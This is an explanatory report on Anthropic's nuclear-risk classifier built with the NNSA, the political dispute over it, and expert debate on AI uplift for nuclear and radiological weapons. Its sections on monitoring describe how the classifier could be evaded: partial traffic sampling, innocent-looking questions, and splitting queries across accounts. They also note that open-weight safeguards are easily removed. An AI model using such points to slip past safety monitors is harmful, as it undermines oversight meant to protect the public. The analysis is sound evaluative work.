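In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries.

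The Pentagon's label does not directly bind the NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department, but the president's order covers every federal agency. Within a week, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) identified the classifier as a joint project that the order might affect. Whether the order stops the testing depends on what counts as use. The NNSA has to run Claude in order to red-team it, so a literal reading would end the testing. An official who wanted to continue could argue that looking for dangers in a product is different from relying on it.

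The national laboratories faced a related problem, since they also do research for the military. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the label was meant to cover all federal contractors or only those working with the Pentagon. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump*, Amodei said the law limited the use of Claude only in work done directly under Pentagon contracts, and he promised to challenge the decision in court. Hegseth's original order was much broader and barred the military's contractors and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using the model. Some compliance teams froze new projects or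 separated accounts by contract.

Later reports show the government making exceptions for other agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the New York Times, describes a deal approved by the White House chief of staff. The NSA (National Security Agency) intercepts communications and is separate from the NNSA. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that some NSA offices could no longer use Anthropic's newest model. The administration separately banned the latest Claude models over cybersecurity concerns and lifted the ban after several weeks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

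These reports don't show what happened to the NNSA's testing, and its status in late 2026 remains unclear. Before the dispute, Anthropic hoped to extend the relationship. In its plans for the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier and the work at Livermore as past projects with the Energy Department and said it aspired to help researchers across the country's laboratories.

A break would affect the testing more than the classifier. Anthropic can keep running the classifier because it built it and has the list of warning signs. It would have more trouble replacing the tests, because as of November 2025 it had no nuclear evaluations of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer names nuclear risk, does not require it to develop any.

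### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. It works much like an email spam filter, but checks for signs that a user may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. This is difficult because students, engineers, doctors, journalists and historians have good reasons to ask about nuclear subjects, and many of their questions contain the same words as dangerous ones.

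After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that can examine conversations as they happen.

The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic did not want to give a government agency its customers' conversations, so they then tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the agency to generate harmful and harmless test prompts, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

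In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in the headlines. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but Axios later corrected it. The distinction matters because a miss may leave an attacker unnoticed, while a false alarm bothers an innocent user or wastes a reviewer's time.

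Anthropic presented the classifier as a tool against nuclear weapons development. Its announcement does not mention radiological weapons, although the wider partnership with the NNSA covers both. The classifier might therefore miss a conversation about misusing radioactive material, unless the unpublished list also includes signs of such misuse.

### How much can 300 prompts show?

Based on the published figures, only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, and the other 3.8% were all harmful prompts it missed. Those misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so harmful prompts were about 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or 73%, of the total. That is about 220 prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11.

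A classifier with a low error rate would often produce zero false alarms in 80 attempts by luck. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 80 attempts, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. By the usual statistical standard, the test can therefore rule out error rates above about 3.7%, but not lower ones. A classifier that flagged one in every 30 harmless conversations could still have passed.

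By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate after a test without errors is about 3 divided by the number of prompts tested. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the test could only have shown that the rate was probably below 1%. To show that it was below one in 100,000, Anthropic would have needed about 300,000 harmless prompts and no mistakes.

The estimate of the miss rate is more reliable because harmful prompts were more numerous. With 11 misses in 220 harmful prompts, the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 3% and 9%.

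These calculations assume that the prompts resemble real conversations and that Anthropic had not tuned the classifier on them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic admits that its invented prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It also improved the classifier over several rounds and did not say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts. If some of the prompts used for scoring had also guided those improvements, the scores would overstate the classifier's performance.

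Anthropic wrote that the absence of false alarms suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to support so strong a claim, and false alarms soon appeared in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

### Why rare misuse produces false alarms

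Very few people who talk to Claude are trying to build a nuclear weapon, so even a low false alarm rate can leave reviewers with far more false alarms than real cases. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful and the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would face about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. The classifier also misses about one real case in 20, so reviewers would sometimes check about 1,000 false alarms without finding the real case.

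| Share of harmless conversations flagged | False alarms per real case, if 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 3.7%, the highest rate that fits the test | About 3,700 |
| 1% | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 100 |
| 0.001% | About 1 |

For about half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only one in 100,000 harmless conversations. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 300,000 error-free test prompts. The share of conversations that are harmful is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published a figure. If the real share were one in ten million, every number in the right-hand column would be 100 times larger.

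The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. It treats every harmless conversation as equally likely to cause a false alarm, but a filter for nuclear weapons should almost never flag a conversation about recipes or tax forms. Suppose that only one conversation in 1,000 concerns a nuclear subject and that the classifier makes mistakes only on those conversations. Then 100,000 conversations include 100 nuclear ones, 99 of them harmless, and a 1% error rate produces about one false alarm for each real case. The actual number of false alarms depends on how many innocent people discuss nuclear subjects, which rises whenever those subjects are in the news.

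Anthropic also uses a second check, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that added context, it correctly identified the conversations about the Middle East as harmless. A second check that dismissed 99% of false alarms would reduce them from 1,000 to 10 for each real case, which human reviewers could manage. It could also dismiss some real cases, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for this stage.

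If Anthropic automatically blocked every conversation the classifier flagged, some students and engineers would be blocked by mistake, without review. In August 2025, it was using the classifier experimentally to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic. Monitoring is less disruptive for innocent users, but the classifier doesn't check the rest of the traffic. Anthropic did not publish the percentage. If it was 10%, the classifier would catch only about 9.5% of individual harmful conversations.

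Someone working seriously on a weapon would probably need more than one conversation, which makes detection more likely. If 10% of traffic is monitored and the classifier's success in each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmful conversations is about 86%. A careful attacker would break that assumption by learning which questions look innocent or by spreading the questions over several accounts.

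Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of its own red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, entered during routine testing. This shows that the classifier worked in the live system. But the red-teamers were not trying to evade it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle people who were. Anthropic also judged which real conversations were harmless without access to the classified information available to the NNSA's reviewers, who checked only the invented prompts.

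### Khlaaf's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Heidy Khlaaf, the project's best-known critic, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that models know any nuclear secrets. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater".

In the October 2025 *Wired* article, she extended the argument to the NNSA's tests. She said that if the agency's testers failed to get dangerous answers from Claude, the most likely reason was that the model lacked the relevant training, and their failure would not prove that they had asked the right questions. In her view, a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate.

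An Anthropic spokesperson replied in the same article that much of the company's safety work is building systems in advance to identify and reduce future risks, and that the classifier was one example. This argument does not depend on Claude being dangerous today, so it is a better response to the criticism that the classifier is unnecessary than to the criticism that it is inadequate.

The classifier could be of some use even if Khlaaf is right that Claude knows no secrets, because it looks for suspicious users as well as dangerous answers. Someone who persistently asks for help with a nuclear weapon may deserve attention whether or not the help was any good. The list of indicators for spotting such users does not have to come from Claude's answers, because the NNSA knows from its own work what weapons development involves. Anthropic says only that the red-teaming informed the list, so outsiders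 cannot tell how much of it is based on the inconclusive results that Khlaaf describes.

Her objection is stronger when applied to the wording of Anthropic's announcement, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. In nuclear policy, safeguards are measures such as inspections and the accounting of nuclear material. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines their objective as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through the early detection of misused material or technology. A classifier detects suspicious conversations but cannot tell whether nuclear material is missing. Khlaaf told *Wired* that the project was far from the legal and technical meaning of "safeguards".

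She also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to highly sensitive national security data. The testing partnership, as Anthropic describes it, gives the company little such data. The NNSA keeps the questions and answers, and Anthropic receives summaries and a list that the agency has cleared. The concern applies more to the laboratories' own use of commercial models, where staff may enter details of their work every day. For Livermore, Anthropic planned a service that would meet a high federal security standard for unclassified data, as FedScoop reported, so the arrangement did not give Claude access to the laboratory's weapons secrets. For the Genesis Mission, Anthropic hoped to go further, with tools that have "deep context on scientists' work" and active support from its engineers. The more closely a company works with a laboratory, the more it could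 learn about sensitive research, even if every document is unclassified.

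## Could an AI model meaningfully help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon?

For a nuclear weapon, the answer depends largely on whether the person already has fissile material. Specialists writing on the question since 2025 mostly doubt that a model would bring a terrorist group much closer to a bomb, because it cannot supply uranium or plutonium. Some worry more about governments, which can produce the material themselves. Radiological weapons are easier to make and do less harm, and there is some evidence that a model can help with them.

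### Knowledge and material

The sceptical argument starts from how much is already public. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), write that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group outside a government. They accept, citing a 2006 academic article, that such a group might be able to build a crude device from published information. They see the main bottleneck as nuclear material, which governments keep behind armed guards and fortified barriers. If they are right, a model that explains the published literature more clearly does not remove the main obstacle for terrorists. A model also cannot supply the industry that a group would need to produce the material itself.

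*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds that models learn from large amounts of relevant data, so they help most with work that is already in digital form. Biologists can store a pathogen's genome as a file, but much of the skill in making a nuclear weapon exists only in classified archives or among people who have done the work.

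Bajema and Zarka also ask why anyone who wanted such a weapon would turn to AI, a question they think the debate usually skips. They stress that ability is different from intent, and the history of nuclear weapons supports this. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know the whole process of producing nuclear material but have never built a nuclear weapon.

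The scarcity of material is a stronger argument than the one made by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who doubts that models contain any nuclear secrets. A better-trained model could contain such secrets, but scarce material would still hold a small group back.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Some of the best evidence on how far public knowledge goes toward designing a nuclear weapon comes from the 1960s. In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began paying three physicists, who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support, and asked them to imagine a small country that wanted a few weapons powerful enough to affect its foreign relations. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because it tested how easily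 one more country could join the nuclear powers. It ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The public summary is heavily redacted, but Livermore's weapons experts apparently found the design credible.

Sceptics can take this as proof that design was never the main obstacle. Three newcomers produced a design with a 1960s library, and the public literature has grown enormously since. At least for design, the result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified.

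The same facts also support a more worrying interpretation. The work took three people with doctorates in physics and a good deal of their time. Few terrorist groups could recruit such a team, so a model that could replace it would let many more people produce a credible design. The physicists also reached their design using public information, as Howard Morland later did with the hydrogen bomb, so a developer can't assume that a model is harmless because its training data was public.

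Both readings concern only the design. The team did not have to obtain material, make parts or assemble a device, and those stages depend more on tacit knowledge. The physicists also could not have been sure that their design would work, since judging it took Livermore's experts and their secret knowledge. Someone who got a design from a model would find it even harder to be sure, because models sometimes give wrong answers with complete confidence. A government could check the design by experiment, but a group that had stolen enough material for one device would have much less room for error.

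### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the danger. All the probabilities in it are invented. Suppose that a group trying to build a nuclear weapon must obtain the material, arrive at a design that works and construct the device. Its chance of getting the material is 0.001, its chance of a working design is then 0.3, and its chance of constructing the device after that is 0.2. The chance of completing all three steps is the product:

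0.001 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00006

That is six in 100,000. Now suppose that a model raises the chance of a working design to 0.9:

0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.00018

The model has tripled the group's chance of success, an absolute increase of only about one in 8,300. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths from the attempt rise from 6 to 18.

AI developers measure uplift, so they tend to focus on the tripling. Officials who guard nuclear material want to know how likely an attack is, and that chance is still below one in 5,000. Safety frameworks differ in the same way. OpenAI's definition of a nuclear capability counts any significant acceleration of a weapons programme, which is a relative measure. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm", an absolute measure on which 12 extra expected deaths is a small number.

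| Invented case | Material | Design | Construction | Chance of a weapon | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group without a model | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.00006 | 6 |
| A model improves the design | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.00018 | 18 |
| A model improves the chance of getting material | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.00018 | 18 |
| Government with its own material, no model | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Depends on use |
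| The same government with a model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Depends on use |

The table also shows where the disagreements are. One is about how good the group's design would have been without AI. A sceptic persuaded by the Nth Country Experiment might put the figure at 0.8, in which case a model that raises it to 0.9 increases the expected toll only from 16 to 18. Someone who thinks few groups could assemble such a team would start from a much lower figure.

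Another disagreement is about whether AI can change the chance of obtaining material. Help with design has a limited effect because a probability cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect design would make the original group only 3.3 times as likely to succeed. The chance of obtaining material starts so low that it could grow by a much larger factor. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.003 would help the group almost as much as perfecting the design, so a model that had no secret weapons information but was slightly useful to thieves could be almost as dangerous as one that made the design perfect.

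The last two rows change only the attacker. The same help that raised the small group's chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points raises that of a government with its own material by 12. A real government would start with better odds than the table assumes, so the model would add less, but the gain would still be far larger than the small group's.

The calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, and this may be its most doubtful assumption. If a model made the project look feasible, more groups or governments might try.

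### Help for governments

Allison and Herzog make the fullest published case for worrying about states. Producing fissile material requires large facilities and leaves signs that inspectors and satellites can find, whereas turning it into a weapon can be done in small laboratories and is hard to observe. Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on detecting production. Allison and Herzog fear that AI, together with modern manufacturing, could make production easier to hide, help a programme buy or make parts that export controls would deny it, and replace some of the experienced staff it would otherwise need.

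They think this could happen without anyone wanting it to. Companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that skill carries over to designing bombs, even though no company would invest in a tool for that purpose. In their worst case, which they present as a possibility and not a forecast, the most advanced systems could rival a whole weapons design team within a few years.

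Allison and Herzog consider an objection, which they attribute to the political scientist Montgomery, that governments have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes because they lacked the skills and institutions to use complicated equipment. They reply that AI is different because scientists everywhere already use commercial models in their ordinary work. This seems right for calculations and literature searches, but it is less convincing for industrial work, where the old difficulty was getting machinery to run reliably.

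The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, found similar worries when it interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Several had serious concerns that AI and advanced manufacturing could make weapons material easier to get, especially through secret uranium enrichment, the process that concentrates the form of uranium a weapon needs. One pointed out that making a single weapon takes far less enrichment than fuelling a civilian power reactor for a year, so a secret plant could be much smaller than a commercial one. Several thought that AI might help a programme recognise dead ends. Judge Warren had feared in 1979 that Morland's article would do the same for a medium-sized country.

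The same interviewees emphasised how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Bajema and Zarka's chapter on nuclear weapons is titled "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which suggests that AI will help existing programmes more than newcomers. This is a reason to doubt that AI would help terrorists much, but a government with a secret programme would want that efficiency, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

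### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of the contest between countries that hide nuclear programmes and those that look for them. It gives each side a score. The hiders' score, P(t), stands for technology that helps conceal a programme, and the searchers' score, D(t), for technology that helps detect one. The authors call the difference between them the Relative Advantage Index:

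RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The searchers start ahead, 50 to 20. The hiders' score rises smoothly towards a ceiling, which represents the limits of materials and physics however good AI becomes. The searchers' score rises in occasional steps, because governments have historically improved detection after a crisis. When the index is negative, a secret programme will probably be discovered. As the index rises above zero, the chance of discovery falls, but never below 10%.

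The model uses an assumed rate of about one secret attempt worldwide every twenty years. This rate is based partly on a 0.5% chance per year that each of roughly ten capable countries starts a programme, and partly on the number of secret programmes that came to light after 1991. In some versions of the model, attempts also become up to four times as frequent as hiding gains an advantage over detection. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ, which gives the following results.

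| How fast technology for hiding improves | Attempts at a steady rate | Attempts rise as detection weakens | Attempts rise, but governments invest early in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 16% | 16% | Almost none |
| Doubles in about two years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every seven months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The largest number, 76%, depends more on behaviour than on technology. If the rate of attempts stays steady, the fastest progress in AI only doubles the risk, from 16% to 33%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that countries grow bolder when they think nobody can catch them.

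The model's results are weak evidence that AI will help states hide nuclear programmes, because the model assumes that it will. Allison and Herzog base the pace of hiding technology partly on the general rate of AI progress, including a trend in which some AI abilities double every seven months, so in the model general AI progress directly makes nuclear programmes easier to hide. Whether that happens is the main point in dispute. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction, and the model is useful for that. In the model, detection matters most while hiding and detection technology are closely matched, and early investment in detection could offset moderate AI progress but not the fastest.

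### Theft, hacking and long projects

A group without a nuclear industry would have to get its material from someone who has it. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the VCDNP brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts to consider what AI could add to the threat of such a group acquiring material. They chose the subject partly to avoid the problem of secrecy, since people can discuss how to protect material without discussing how to design weapons.

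The experts expected AI to help mainly with choosing a target and planning, according to Case Lackner and Kara. Civilian nuclear facilities publish more about themselves than most people could usefully digest, and a model can process it quickly. The experts thought this would speed up existing kinds of attack rather than create new ones. Some doubted that the ability was new, because older software could already sift large amounts of data. Attacking the best-protected sites would probably still require someone to get inside.

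Those meetings took place in July and October 2025, and the experts mentioned that models could write code for cyberattacks on nuclear facilities. Eleven months after the second meeting, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. This rating does not show that nuclear sites are vulnerable, since operators isolate their most important control systems from outside networks. But an assessment based on 2025 models probably understates how much the best models could help with the hacking part of an attack.

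Models that work for long periods could matter for a similar reason. A chatbot that answers one question at a time leaves the user to organise the project, which may be what an amateur does worst. A system that could work toward a goal for weeks might keep track of suppliers, detect that a plan had failed and propose another. The 2025 discussions covered such systems, but the published experiments are weak evidence about them, because participants in the study by Gupta and colleagues had only hours with the model. A project that lasts weeks also gives the developer, the police and suppliers more chances to notice it.

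Safeguards on AI models cannot reliably stop all such help. Case Lackner and Kara note that people can easily disable them on models whose weights anyone can download. They conclude that most of the burden will fall on those who protect nuclear material, whatever the AI companies do.

### If the estimate is wrong

Some people accept that AI help is probably unimportant but still want strong precautions, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. The estimate in the invented example depends heavily on the 0.001 chance of getting material. If the true chance were 0.01, the model's contribution would rise from 12 expected deaths to 120. Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten, because nuclear thefts are rare and successful ones may never be discovered. The death toll could also exceed 100,000, and one explosion might lead to a war or to retaliation against the wrong country.

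The reply is that the same reasoning would justify precautions against almost any remote danger, so it can't show how much effort this one deserves. The reasoning also supports guarding the material, because if uncertainty about theft is the biggest source of error, reducing the chance of theft helps whether or not AI turns out to be useful to the thief. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point, suggesting that testing the defences of nuclear facilities may be more appropriate than concentrating on what models can do. This advice is convenient for the Forum's members, who are AI developers, but that doesn't make it wrong.

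### Radiological weapons

Very little of the sceptical case applies to radiological weapons, because radiological material is much easier to get than nuclear material. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the imagined radiological attacker was a lone man with $7,500, while the nuclear smuggler had $75,000 and only had to acquire and move the material.

The radiological uplift in that experiment suggests that amateurs make technical mistakes even in a simple plan, and that a model can correct them. This counts against the sceptics' argument that a crude device requires too little knowledge for a model to add much.

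A radiological attack would do less harm than a nuclear one, but it is more likely to succeed, so the risk is not negligible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 0.05 chance of getting the material, a 0.5 chance of a workable plan and a 0.4 chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.01. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 0.8, the overall chance rises to 0.016, which is 1.6 times as high, compared with three times in the nuclear example. With the 1,500 deaths that Sandia estimated for a large dirty bomb, the expected toll still rises by 9 deaths, against 12 for the nuclear weapon, and the expected damage rises by $180 million.

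Different inputs would give a different ranking, but someone who dismisses radiological help because a dirty bomb kills fewer people is considering only one of the numbers in the comparison. Most of the harm from a dirty bomb also depends on how the public reacts, not on how expertly the attacker built it.

Sabotage of a nuclear facility is a separate radiological danger and could do much more damage than a dirty bomb. The specialists who met in 2025 ranked it and the theft of weapons material as the two most severe outcomes. An attacker would have to get past several independent layers of protection, and a model might help most with hacking, not with knowledge of radiation. Case Lackner and Kara left the radioactive sources that could go into a dirty bomb out of their study to keep it manageable, although they note that the same question applies to the places that hold them. These specialists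 have therefore paid less attention to dirty bombs than to sabotage, even though a dirty bomb attack is more likely.

### What the specialists' evidence is worth

Bajema and Zarka spent a year studying AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They relied on experts who advise government decision-makers, because they found much of the existing literature speculative and knew of few historical cases to study. They interviewed specialists, surveyed them on how AI might affect each stage of developing a weapon, and then held a workshop to work through scenarios for the next five to ten years. They concluded that the combination of AI and these weapons is in a "critical period of evolution" that governments should monitor, though it is not yet a revolution.

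The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary. Shaw and colleagues describe their report as a range of views rather than a consensus. They deliberately focused on how new technology affects existing nuclear forces, not on whether AI could help weaker attackers acquire a weapon. Their few pages on the spread of nuclear weapons are therefore a useful list of concerns but a poor measure of how common they are.

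In RAND's *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) write that AI could help governments and other groups gain more sophisticated or destabilising weapons capabilities, and could also improve detection and defence. The paper sets out a research agenda based on five expert workshops and does not estimate how much a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

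The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, reviews the scientific research on general-purpose AI. Security Management's article on the 2026 edition, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, names deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the areas of growing concern. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, which fits the general view that biology is the more urgent problem. The omission is not a finding that the nuclear risk is low.

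These assessments are also not fully independent of each other. The Frontier Model Forum and Case Lackner and Kara drew on the same meetings, which the Forum funded. The VCDNP published both Case Lackner and Kara's paper and Bajema and Zarka's, though Case Lackner and Kara state that the views in theirs are their own. The three assessments' agreement on the importance of material is still persuasive because it rests on physics and decades of experience protecting nuclear sites. Their agreement about what AI can add deserves less weight because it comes from expert discussion, and none of the three tested a model.
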